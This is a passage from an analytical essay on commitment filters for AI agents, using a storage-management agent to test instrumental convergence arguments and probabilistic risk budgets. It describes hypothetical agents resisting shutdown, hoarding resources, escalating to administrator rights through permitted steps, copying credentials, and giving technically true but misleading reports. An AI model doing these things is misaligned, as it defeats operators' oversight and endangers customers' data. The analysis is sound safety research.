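A designer who exempts C1 from the override doesn't have to decide how large a gain would justify reconsidering it. The filter still drops any option it flags as incompatible with C1, and no gain in savings, time or access sends that option to deliberation. In Cariani's notation, options that conflict with C1 have an infinite threshold on every dimension. The agent can still reconsider ordinary intentions, such as its plan to compress files on Tuesday.

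Unlike a rule-checker that vetoes actions, an exemption also saves effort, because the agent spends no time weighing options it is never allowed to adopt. In the storage example, the exemption has little downside while compression is available, since the harmless plan already meets the $3,000 target. If compression fails, the agent misses the target by $1,800 a month and has to tell the operator.

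The exemption can also rule out exceptions that the operator would want. Suppose moving to another storage company would save $5,000 a month but leave each file without a restorable backup for one minute. The operator might accept that small risk, but an agent that can't reconsider C1 will drop the option without comparing the risk with the saving. Pollack's finding that commitment never reduced average performance doesn't settle how much these missed opportunities matter, because the agents in that experiment could finish one goal and move on to another. The storage agent has to keep C1 indefinitely, so the opportunities it misses can accumulate for years.

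Bratman faces a related problem in defending people's habit of not reconsidering their intentions. He argues that the good consequences of a habit can make it rational to follow the habit on a particular occasion. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had criticised similar arguments about moral rules as "rule-worship", because they would have people obey a useful rule even when breaking it would clearly be better. To avoid this objection, Bratman applies his argument only to cases in which a person doesn't deliberate about whether to reconsider.

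An exemption for C1 goes further, because it applies even if the agent notices that an exception looks better. Smart's objection is strongest when someone can reliably tell that breaking the rule would be better. The operator may exempt C1 because she doesn't trust the agent to tell when that is so, especially when its target gives it a reason to find exceptions. She then accepts some missed savings to reduce the risk of losing the customers' files.

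She can recover some of those savings by having the agent refer valuable exceptions to her. The override would still fire for the move to another storage company, but it would send the proposal to her instead of to the agent's deliberation, and C1 would stay in force until she answered. This takes her time and may delay a useful change. With a low threshold, she would also receive many bad proposals, including the one to delete the backups, and might start approving them without reading them carefully.

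Exempt commitments can also conflict with one another. Suppose the operator orders the agent to stop while it is moving the only backup of a file, and stopping halfway would destroy it. Carrying on violates C3, the commitment to stop when told, and stopping violates C1. If both are exempt and have equal priority, the filter rejects both options and deliberation can't resolve the conflict. Weld and Etzioni's "dont-disturb" constraints avoid this problem because an agent can satisfy all of them by doing nothing, but here stopping would lose the file. The designer has to decide in advance which commitment takes precedence. If C3 does, the file is lost, but the operator can always stop the agent.

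## Which harmful subgoals a filter can exclude in principle

Exempting C1, the backup commitment, from the override keeps the agent from reopening it, but C1 still excludes a harm only if it covers that harm and the agent recognises it. To judge how much protection that gives, a designer needs to know which harmful subgoals to expect. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few subgoals help with very many final goals. It suggests that an agent may try to avoid shutdown, gain resources, preserve its goals and sometimes deceive people. Most arguments for the thesis assume an agent that does whatever best serves its goals, so they may not apply to one that screens its options first.

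### Why many goals favour the same subgoals

Omohundro and Bostrom start from what almost any goal requires. Suppose an AI system always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. Like the storage agent, it has a reason to keep running. It also has a reason to preserve its goal, because a system with another goal would make fewer paperclips, and to gather resources, because it can turn them into paperclips. The same reasoning works for most other goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) points out that this reasoning can also lead to deception. If the operators specified the goal incorrectly, the system has a reason to hide the mistake so that they don't correct it.

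Benson-Tilsen and Soares turn the argument about resources into a theorem. They divide the world into regions. An agent's actions in a region can change its state, and can use up or produce resources that the agent can spend elsewhere. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state *sᵢ* of each region,

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

and it chooses the feasible strategy with the highest total. Suppose it is indifferent to region *i*, and let *u* be the best result it can get in the other regions without resources from *i*. If it can extract resources from *i* at no lasting cost, and those resources would let it do better than *u*, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from *i*. A strategy that leaves region *i* alone scores at most *u* elsewhere and gains nothing in *i* to make up for it.

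An agent that cares about region *i* will still take its resources if they are useful enough elsewhere. If the state of *i* can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, every optimal strategy extracts resources from *i* when they make possible a result elsewhere better than *u* + Δ. Suppose the storage agent wants to save as much money as it can and values the customer backups at $3,000 a month. Deleting them saves $3,500, so every optimal plan deletes them. If the agent valued them at $4,000, it would keep them only until the company grew enough for deletion to save more than that.

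A filter avoids this problem because it removes strategies from the feasible set instead of lowering their scores. The agent then chooses the best remaining strategy and can't choose a removed one, however large the gain. But the theorem still applies to the remaining strategies, so the agent will take any useful resource that its commitments don't cover, such as a spare copy of its credentials.

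In the model, regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and the agent always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that both assumptions are unrealistic, and that a real agent with limited abilities might never discover the harmful strategy.

### From what would help to what an agent will do

Thorstad objects that agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the others. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that arguments for catastrophe must show *how much* power agents will seek, since many people want money but very few want to rule the world.

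An agent with commitments resembles Thorstad outside the bank, but if it weighs those commitments against its gains, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem shows that a large enough gain will outweigh them. The agent can avoid this by ruling out options that violate its commitments before it compares gains. Thorstad's point about degree is less reassuring to someone running a storage system, because even an agent with modest goals could keep a spare set of credentials.

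In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or several stages, Gallow finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards choices that allow more choices later, and, in many decisions, towards keeping its present desires. None of these is a bias towards survival or resources as such. For example, an agent might choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, which carries a one-in-six chance of dying and offers the same choice again if the agent survives. The bias towards later choices makes the agent more likely to play.

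These results weaken the thesis but only partly reassure an operator. Gallow also proves that an agent with random desires and *n* available acts chooses any particular one with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, provided that the agent can care about the act itself as well as the result. With four acts, that is at least 12.5 per cent for each. If an operator needs one of those acts never to happen, it isn't enough that the act is no more likely than the others.

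Commitment alone doesn't remove the biases. Gallow considers an agent that picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, even if another course would later serve it better. Suppose such an agent sees a different prize on each of ten days, can take only one, and must take the last if it gets that far. Nine of its ten possible plans begin with waiting, so if each plan is equally likely to suit it best, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will wait on the first day. A storage agent that chose this way might pick a plan that includes copying its credentials on Tuesday, and its commitment to the plan would then make it more likely to go through with the copying. The commitments that protect customers therefore have to be in place before the agent chooses its plan.

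### Ranking options by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He measures power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If an agent could achieve everything from position A that it could from position B, and more, then an agent with random goals is more likely to choose A. Survival and administrator rights roughly fit this description. An agent that keeps running can always do nothing, with the same result as if someone had switched it off, and an agent with administrator rights can leave them unused.

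Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and always predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

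| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance of a good outcome if it can make one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Content with any outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Content with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which position is more powerful depends on what the agent wants. The trade-offs between positions shrink as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict behaviour best when agents have a good chance of getting close to absolute power.

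Tarsney also considers agents with an aversion to seeking power. A strong enough aversion could stop an agent from taking power in any given case, but someone who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. The storage agent's operator knows more because she chose its commitments.

But Tarsney's definition also implies that a commitment reduces an agent's power, since it takes options away. An agent that can edit its commitments therefore has a reason to remove them, unless it values them or another commitment forbids the edit. Gallow observes that more options also require more deliberation, so an agent might prefer a shorter list. Reducing deliberation was the filter's original purpose, but this is unlikely to be worth as much to the agent as the $3,500 a month it gives up because of C1.

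### How the agent selects its plans

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a related theorem by reassigning an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes. At least as many reassignments favour keeping options open as favour shutdown, which leads to no other state. Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which the designers replace shutdown with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, agents would now tend to enter the network, so the designers could remove the danger by adding harmless states. But if a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and shutdown, then we can infer little about what agents will do from the number of states an option leads to.

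Thorstad also doubts that reassigning rewards describes how agents acquire values. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, it isn't just luck that the values aren't reversed. Similarly, a designer who builds in C1 doesn't leave it to chance whether the agent protects backups.

Every convergence argument depends on an assumption about how an agent generates and selects plans. The agent's surroundings determine which plans would work and how much it must give up to act safely, but not which plan it picks. If compression is impossible, for example, a storage agent that selects plans by savings alone will do something harmful to reach its target, while one that screens its plans will miss the target. Adding a filter changes how the agent selects plans, so arguments about pure maximisers no longer apply to the options that the filter removes.

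### Whether agents must preserve their goals

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler dispute one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to its goals. If an agent drops a goal on Monday, it no longer has that goal on Tuesday, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, but deny that giving it up is irrational.

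In an online discussion with Southan, a critic gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and must keep the goal to get one. Southan and colleagues answer that by the time she fails to finish the wall, painting it is no longer her goal.

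For an agent that plans ahead, the critic has the better case. On Monday the storage agent judges its plans by Friday's bill, and that bill will be too high if the agent drops the target on Tuesday. So it has a reason to keep the target, even if dropping it wouldn't be irrational in Southan and colleagues' sense. In a BDI architecture, though, the persistence of C1 depends on the rules for dropping intentions, and a designer can make these strict whether or not rationality requires it.

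### Five conditions for exclusion

Suppose the agent proposes a subgoal *g* that would cause a harm *h*. For *h* to be the reason that the filter excludes *g*, five conditions must hold:

1. Coverage: a commitment forbids *h*.
2. Prediction: the agent's beliefs imply that *g* would cause *h*.
3. Passage: *g* goes through the filter before the agent acts on it.
4. No override: nothing sends *g* to deliberation after the filter has dropped it.
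5. Persistence: the agent still holds the commitment when *g* comes up.

These conditions are sufficient if the filter also computes the conflict correctly. Persistence puts the commitment among those the filter checks, coverage and prediction make *g* conflict with it, passage ensures that the filter compares the two, and the lack of an override means the result is not overturned. If any condition fails, the filter can drop *g* only for an unrelated reason, such as a clash with another job.

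The prediction condition is hard to meet, because the 1988 test passes an option if the agent can keep its commitments in even one world that fits its beliefs. The test therefore doesn't exclude an option just because the agent considers harm likely.

The table applies the conditions to the four subgoals, assuming the agent has only C1, C2 (use only the permissions granted) and C3 (stop when the operator says so).

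| Condition | Avoiding shutdown | Gaining resources | Preserving goals | Deceiving people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | C3 forbids disobeying a stop order, but not discouraging one | C2 forbids taking new access, but not hoarding what the agent may use | Only if the agent would exceed its permissions | Only if the lie would break another commitment |
| Prediction | Easy for a postponed stop, harder for a job that later restarts the agent | Easy for the agent's own holdings, harder for effects on others | Requires a forecast of what the operator will try to change | Requires a forecast of what people will believe |
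| Passage | Fails if the agent simply doesn't respond to an order | Fails for purchases inside an unexamined recipe | Fails if the agent simply ignores an update | Fails if the agent never treats the wording of a report as an option |
| No override | At risk if extra working time triggers it | At risk if savings or access trigger it | At risk if progress towards the present target triggers it | At risk if the operator's approval triggers it |
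| Persistence | C3 must survive an order that the agent missed | C2 must survive an earlier breach | The commitment must survive a change of target | The commitment must survive an earlier lie |

Gaining resources is the easiest of these to cover, because a commitment can specify a quantity. If the agent has permission to rent servers, C2 doesn't stop it from reserving ten that it may never need. A $200 limit on unused capacity would stop it, and the agent can check its own spending.

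Avoiding shutdown is harder to exclude because an agent can do it without disobeying anyone. Suppose the storage agent arranges its work so that stopping it at any time on Thursday would leave files half moved. It will still stop if the operator tells it to, but she may hesitate to give the order. To exclude this, she needs a commitment that the agent won't make stopping it more disruptive, and the agent has to predict how its plans affect her choices.

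To stop the agent from preserving its goals, the operator can add a commitment to leave her able to change its goals and commitments. C1 then has to withstand revision by the agent but not by her. An agent focused on savings therefore has another way around C1, which is to persuade her to lift it.

Deception therefore threatens every commitment that the operator can lift, and it is also the hardest subgoal to write a rule against. If the rule only forbids stating what the agent believes to be false, the agent can still copy its credentials and report, truthfully, that the bill is on target and every file has a backup. The operator will assume that nothing else important has happened. A rule against knowingly leaving her with any false belief would forbid this report, but any short report may leave the reader with some false belief. The filter would then block many harmless reports unless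 the agent could judge which omissions matter.

### Harm that is neither an end nor a means

An operator might try to screen only what an agent is aiming at. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines this precisely as the intention *with which* an agent acts, meaning its reasons for acting. In a BDI architecture, by contrast, an intention is an item the agent stores. In the simplest version of the paper's definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would become just as good for the agent once the same outcome was guaranteed under it.

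In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get it anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway.

Two complications lead to the full definition. Someone may give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to reduce her taxes, when no single benefit would be enough. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to be the reason for acting, but require the smallest set that works, so that joining the charity's mailing list doesn't count. Circumstances matter too. If a spy signals to submarines to lure them into a minefield, but one misses the signal and wanders in by chance, the spy didn't intentionally cause that. Let π be the agent's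 actual policy, π′ an alternative, *Y* a set of outcomes and *W* the circumstances in which each of them counts. The agent intends *Y* in *W* if, for some available π′,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with *Y* fixed in *W* as π would have made it],

and no smaller *Y* or *W* would satisfy this.

When the storage agent deliberately deletes the backups, the harm that C1 is meant to prevent counts as a side effect under the test, which is an awkward result. If the company were sure to stop paying for the backup disks anyway, the agent would have no reason to delete anything, so it intends that saving. But if customers were sure to lose the ability to restore their files anyway, the disks would still cost $3,500 a month and the agent would still have a reason to delete the backups, so it doesn't intend that loss.

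Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. An agent that cares only about the storage bill therefore never intends to destroy customers' ability to restore files, because that ability doesn't affect the bill. Instrumental subgoals do count as intended, because they are means to the agent's goal. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that resists being switched off before it has fetched some coffee. It wouldn't need to resist if it were sure to stay on. Screening the agent's aims could therefore catch an attempt to avoid shutdown but miss damage that the agent causes as a side effect.

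As with deleting the encryption keys, the best reply is that the filter checks every effect the agent expects, intended or not. This covers only harms the agent foresees. In an example Ward and colleagues discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was, so a filter relying on his beliefs couldn't have identified the pedestrian either.

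The filter also covers only harms that some commitment forbids, and people rarely write rules against side effects they haven't imagined. The operator could forbid every change the task doesn't require, except for a list of changes she accepts, such as deleting duplicate logs and compressing old files. The agent would ask her about any others it foresees. That would cover harms she hadn't thought of, but if the list were short, she would have to answer many questions about harmless changes.

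### Harm assembled from permitted steps

Suppose the storage agent has permission to create accounts and to assign roles to accounts it has created. On Tuesday it creates an account, on Wednesday it gives the account the administrator role, and on Thursday it logs in. If the filter applies C2 by checking whether the agent has permission for each action, every step passes. The agent then has the administrator rights that the filter refused when the agent requested them directly. A limit of $200 on each purchase fails in the same way, because ten permitted purchases can cost $2,000.

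These combinations get through because the rules apply to single actions. A rule about the resulting state of the world is much harder to evade. Let *k* be the condition that the agent controls no account with administrator rights. Suppose that *k* is true on Monday, and that the filter correctly predicts the result of every action and drops any that would make *k* false. Each permitted action then leaves *k* true, so no sequence of them can make it false. In the example, the filter would drop Wednesday's step. The filter can limit total spending in the same way if the agent keeps a running total.

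The proof assumes that only the agent's screened actions affect *k*, and that their effects are immediate. Suppose there are two complete sets of backups and two copies of the agent are working at the same time. Each copy deletes a different set, predicting that the other set will remain, and no backups are left. Each prediction would have been correct if the other copy had done nothing. The copies need to share a record of planned deletions, and only one should be able to change the backups at a time.

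The agent might also leave the last step to a person, for example by creating an account and asking a colleague to give it administrator rights. The filter would then have to predict the colleague's response. Some harms depend on information the agent has already shared. Two facts that are harmless on their own may together identify a customer, so the agent has to keep track of what it has told each person.

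To catch harmful combinations of steps, the designer can write commitments as conditions on the state of the world and have the agent check whole plans as well as single steps. Checking a whole plan can reveal a delayed harm before the agent starts, but agents often leave later steps open. The designer can therefore also require each step to leave at least one way to continue without breaking any commitment. This requirement still depends on the agent's predictions, but it stops the agent from knowingly entering a position where every option does harm.

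### Commitments that create harmful subgoals

Because C1 is a maintenance goal, it can give the agent a reason to keep running. Suppose the operator orders the storage agent to stop at 18:00 on Thursday, before the nightly backup it was due to run at 22:00. Files that customers added during the day will have no restorable copy unless the backup runs, so C1 gives the agent a reason to resist the order. By Ward and colleagues' test, resisting would be intentional, since the agent would have no reason to do it if the backup were sure to run without it.

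Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a simple model of an agent that interferes with what it values. Each region of its world is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1 in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain energy and use the energy to switch another bit from 0 to 1. As long as it has enough zeros to switch elsewhere, it burns almost every bit in a region it is indifferent to. In a region it cares about, it switches bits to 1 or burns them, and leaves at most one at 0. An agent that cares about backups might likewise take over the servers that hold them or lock out employees who could delete them.

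One reply is that protective subgoals must pass the filter too. C3 would exclude resisting the stop order, and C2 would exclude locking people out without permission. This works when another commitment covers the new harm and takes priority over C1. But the other commitments can cause the same problem. If C3 is a goal of obeying every stop order, the agent could ensure it meets that goal by blocking the operator's messages so that no order arrives.

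If a designer writes commitments as limits on the agent's next action, such as "never delete the last backup", instead of conditions to achieve, the agent doesn't have to keep running to honor them. The limit has to apply to each action separately. Suppose the agent expects a faulty update next week to make it delete five customers' last backups. If its goal is to delete as few last backups as possible over the year, it has a reason to delete one now if that would prevent the update. A limit on the next action forbids that deletion, even though it would save the other five. The agent may therefore have to accept losing the five backups if it has no permitted way to save them.

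New files still have to be backed up every night. Ward and colleagues' test suggests guaranteeing this by means that don't depend on the agent. If the operator has a separate program run the backup whether or not the agent is working, stopping the agent no longer puts the new files at risk. The agent then has no reason based on C1 to resist being stopped, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the filter to exclude resistance on those grounds. However, she has to maintain the second program, and the agent must not be able to switch it off to save money.

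## What uncertainty does to the filter

An option passes the 1988 test if the agent keeps its commitments in at least one possible world, so the test is very lenient when outcomes are uncertain. A hurried move passes even if the storage agent thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the customer backups. A designer could instead require the commitments to hold in every world the agent considers possible, but then almost nothing would pass. Compressing or copying a file carries a tiny chance of corrupting it. Even doing nothing would fail, because a disk may break overnight.

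*Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes an experiment in which an agent watches for a change through unreliable observations and earns a reward for sounding an alarm soon after it happens. The agent has also promised to keep the chance of a false alarm within a limit. With the limit at zero, as in the strict version, the agent could never sound the alarm and earned nothing, however far ahead it planned. With a limit of 5 per cent, it earned rewards.

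The filter must therefore account for how likely a violation is. Even the list of potential effects in a goal-plan tree does not include this likelihood.

### Promising a probability

Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, start from the fact that an agent controls its actions but not their results. On their definition, an agent keeps a probabilistic commitment if it follows a policy that, at the time of the promise, would achieve the promised result with at least the promised probability. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might reach. If Φ is the set of acceptable states, *T* the deadline, *S*(*T*) the state at the deadline and ρ the promised probability, the policy π must satisfy

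Pr(*S*(*T*) ∈ Φ, following π) ≥ ρ.

In their example, a robot can open a gate by remote control and spare a person a detour. The remote works with probability 0.7 on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance that the gate is open after *n* tries is 1 − 0.3ⁿ, which is 0.91 for two tries and 0.973 for three. A robot that promises to open the gate with probability 0.95 must be ready to try up to three times. It has kept its commitment even if all three tries fail, but it has broken it if it planned to stop after one try, even if that try works.

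Under this definition, the robot must also make its third try if the first two fail. Its chance of success is then only 0.7 and can't get back to 0.95, but the third try was part of the policy that justified the promise.

An agent that revises its policy as it learns could still evade its commitment. Suppose the storage agent promises to keep an old archive with probability 0.5, and plans to keep it if a coin lands heads and delete it if the coin lands tails. After heads, the agent could switch to the opposite plan, which would also have satisfied the promise at the start, and delete the archive. It could do the same in reverse after tails, so it would never keep the archive. Zhang and colleagues found a loophole of this kind in an earlier version of their method. Their 2020 version requires a new policy to be at least as likely to succeed from the agent's current state as the old one. After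 heads, the old policy is certain to succeed, so the agent must keep the archive. They prove that an agent replanning in this way keeps its original commitment.

The definition was tested in a maze where one agent could help a second agent reach its goal by shutting a door, though doing so left the first agent somewhat worse off.

| What the first agent did | Chance of shutting the door | Combined reward |
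|---|---|---|
| Followed its own rewards | 1/3 | 13.50 |
| Promised a probability of 0.6 | 0.6 | 15.90 |
| Promised a probability of 0.7 | 0.7 | 16.41 |
| Promised a probability of 0.8 | 0.8 | 15.61 |
| Put the door before everything else | 1 | 15.51 |

Replanning also helped in a simulated rock-collecting task where the best possible average was about 1.5 points. An agent that planned once, looking four steps ahead, earned 0.9, while an agent that looked two steps ahead but replanned every two steps earned 1.31 in about the same computing time.

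The maze result favours a promise weaker than certainty because the first agent could save its effort for the cases where helping required the least sacrifice. The same flexibility is dangerous when a commitment is meant to prevent harm. In another of the experiments, an agent had to reach an exit with probability at least 0.5, and one of three equally likely layouts contained food that rewarded it for staying. The agent stayed in that layout and left in the other two, so it reached the exit with probability 2/3 and failed only where it was rewarded for staying. A storage agent that promised to keep the backups with probability 0.999 could likewise delete them on purpose in the one situation in a thousand where deletion saved the most. A company that tolerates a 0.1 per cent risk from failing disks doesn't mean to allow deliberate deletion. The designer would have to reserve the allowance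 for accidents, for example by also limiting the risk of each action.

### How small risks add up

A limit on single actions is not enough by itself. As an illustration, suppose the filter passes any action with at most a 1 per cent chance of breaching C1, the backup commitment. If the agent takes 100 actions at that limit and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

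*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a general version for a filter that makes mistakes. If each proposed action is a violation with probability *q*, the filter misses a violation with probability β, and the task has *H* steps, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *q*β)ᴴ, again assuming the steps are independent.

If each of 100 steps has a 1 per cent chance of a breach and the breaches aren't independent, the overall chance can be anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent. It is 1 per cent if one faulty disk controller would cause all the breaches or none, and 100 per cent if no two breaches could happen together. A designer who doesn't know how the risks are related can divide the total allowed risk among the steps. Limiting each of the 100 steps to 0.01 per cent keeps the overall chance at or below 1 per cent, however the breaches are related.

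*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a filter on this principle. Each step has its own risk limit, and the limits add up to no more than the total risk allowed. If a proposed action exceeds its limit, the filter substitutes one from a backup policy trained only to avoid violations. However, fixed equal shares can block actions that the total would allow. If a 1 per cent total is split equally over 100 steps, each step's limit is 0.01 per cent, so the filter blocks an action with a 0.5 per cent risk even if the other 99 steps carry none.

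An agent can avoid this waste by keeping a running account of its risk. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) give the agent a risk allowance that it carries from step to step. Before acting, the agent assigns a new allowance to each possible result. The average of these allowances, weighted by probability, can't exceed the agent's current allowance, and each one must be at least the smallest risk achievable from that result. For example, if an agent has 1 per cent left and an action goes well nine times in ten, it could assign 0.5 per cent to the good result and 5.5 per cent to the bad one, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1.

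The total risk provably never exceeds the starting allowance. In simulations that included crossing a bridge over lava and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, the agent stayed within its limit during and after training. Two established methods that build the limit into the training objective also learned to avoid violations, but earned much less reward.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a similar account to agents built on language models. The agent may take a step that uses up the remaining budget exactly, but must then stop. If a step would exceed the budget, the agent must propose another.

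The risk budget has to cover everyone who can cause the harm. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated groups of agents whose actions each passed a separate check. Together, the agents exceeded their customer's risk limit by up to 48 times. A shared budget kept every run within the limit, provided that it counted each action's risk correctly.

Pieces of evidence about a single action can also depend on each other in unknown ways. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent about to send two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives the first a 45 per cent chance of being confidential and the second 25 per cent. A filter that compares each message with a 50 per cent threshold treats both as harmless. But the chance that at least one is confidential is about 59 per cent if the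 two are independent, and could be as high as 70 per cent if they aren't. Assuming independence can also make a precaution look better than it is. If a redaction tool misses a customer's name on the first run, it will miss it on the second, so running it twice doesn't square the failure rate.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound on the violation probability that holds for every possible relationship between the facts. On sequences of shell commands with a 20 per cent limit, their method blocked every sequence it should have, compared with 60 per cent for a method that assumed independence and 72 per cent for separate thresholds. The correct answers in this test came from the exact worst-case risk, calculated from randomly generated probabilities, so the scores measure how closely each method matched that calculation, not how many leaks it prevented. Each check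 took about a fifth of a second on average, which is reasonable for preventing harm but could be too slow for a filter meant to save effort.

On long runs, the bound can rise to 100 per cent even if every starting probability is small. The filter then blocks everything, just as the strict test did.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Most of an agent's options are harmless, which makes even an accurate filter troublesome. As a second illustration, suppose that 1 option in 1,000 is harmful, and that the filter catches 95 per cent of harmful options but also flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 options, the average results are:

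| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Passed | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

These averages don't depend on whether the filter's errors are independent. Fewer than 1 in 20 of the blocked options are harmful, although the filter is right about 98 per cent of all options. Losing 2 per cent of the harmless options hardly matters if the aim is to save effort. But if the aim is to protect backups, each of the five harmful options that get through could be a disaster, and catching more of them usually means blocking more harmless options too.

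Ray measured this trade-off with 23 language models acting as judges of 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations. He set each judge's threshold on half the instructions and tested it on the other half. When the target was to miss at most 10 per cent of violations, one of the better judges missed 1 per cent but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions. When the target was 5 per cent, every judge blocked every instruction.

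The small sample probably explains much of the second result. This kind of calibration needs at least 19 examples of violations to certify a 5 per cent miss rate, and half of 35 is fewer than that. Dividing a 1 per cent limit over 100 steps leaves a miss rate of 0.01 per cent per step, which would take 9,999 examples to certify. Ray points out that calibrating on whole runs removes the need to divide the limit, which would reduce the minimum to 99 runs. But an operator may not have 99 examples of an agent destroying its customers' backups, and doesn't want to collect them.

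### When the agent picks the best survivor

The five leaks in the table would be less alarming if the agent chose among the surviving options at random, because it would almost always pick a harmless one. An agent that maximises savings doesn't choose at random. For a third illustration, suppose the agent has ten harmful options that each save more than any harmless one, and that the filter catches each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

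1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Suppose the agent considers ten harmful options, each ranked above every harmless one, and the filter misses each independently with probability 0.1. The agent picks a harmful option whenever one survives the filter, which happens about two times in three. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the filter would have to catch each option with probability 0.999. If the ten options are variants of one idea and the filter misses either all of them or none, the agent does harm only 10 per cent of the time. If the filter always misses exactly one, the agent does harm every time.

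A more capable planner makes this worse even if it isn't trying to evade the filter, because it finds more high-scoring options and the filter can fail on each one. Blocking can have the same effect. Ray compares two systems whose judges are equally accurate and whose agents behave identically until the filter first blocks something. One agent then stops, while the other proposes a new violation, so tests without blocking can't distinguish the two systems. The filter's two kinds of error also reinforce each other, since wrongly blocking compression leaves the storage agent only harmful ways to reach its target.

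Picking at random among the surviving plans that meet the target would help. The storage agent needs to save $3,000 a month, and saving more isn't part of the task. If 90 of the surviving plans that met this target were harmless, the ten harmful options would give the agent only about a 1 per cent chance of doing harm. This remedy fails when few harmless plans meet the target.

The agent could also run a second check on the winning option, which can be slow because it covers only the option the agent is about to adopt. If it also catches nine in ten harmful options, independently of the first check, the chance that any of the ten harmful options survives both is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10 per cent. But a second check that relies on the same model or records may repeat the first one's mistakes, as with the redaction tool.

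### When the model is wrong

These calculations all assume that the agent's probabilities are roughly right. If the robot knows that a switch works seven times in ten, it can plan to try again. But if someone has cut the cable, the robot's model is wrong, and trying again will not open the gate.

Lowering the filter's threshold reduces known risks but doesn't correct errors in the agent's model. If the storage agent doesn't know that the backups depend on the old encryption keys, it estimates the risk of deleting the keys as zero, which passes any threshold. The result is the same whether the mistake came from an incomplete description, an outdated record or a deliberately false report.

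Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove their guarantee for an agent that knows how its actions affect safety, and they call this a strong assumption. According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), this assumption does not hold in the environments of language-model agents.

A filter can learn the risks from experience, but errors in its estimates weaken its guarantee. *ProSh* (2025) describes a filter whose guarantee loosens by γΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the error in the learned risk estimate and γ is a number just below 1 that sets how much later steps count. If γ is 0.99, an error of only 0.001 raises a limit of 0.01 on the expected penalty for violations by 0.099, to about 0.11.

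An agent can also consider several models at once. The 2020 definition by Zhang and colleagues averages over them, so an agent could meet a 95 per cent promise by keeping it in a model it considers 95 per cent likely and ignoring the rest. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) uses a stricter definition, under which the promised probability must hold in every model the agent considers. If the gate's switch might work with probability 0.7 or only 0.4, a 95 per cent promise then requires six tries, rather than the three that would be enough at 0.7.

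The agent plans to limit its worst loss compared with an agent that knows the true model from the start. In a 13-step test with uncertain rewards, that loss was 5 points, compared with 21 for an agent that considered one step at a time and 31 for one that used the best plan for a single model. The agent kept its commitment in every listed model without giving up much reward, but the method offers no protection if the true model isn't on the list.

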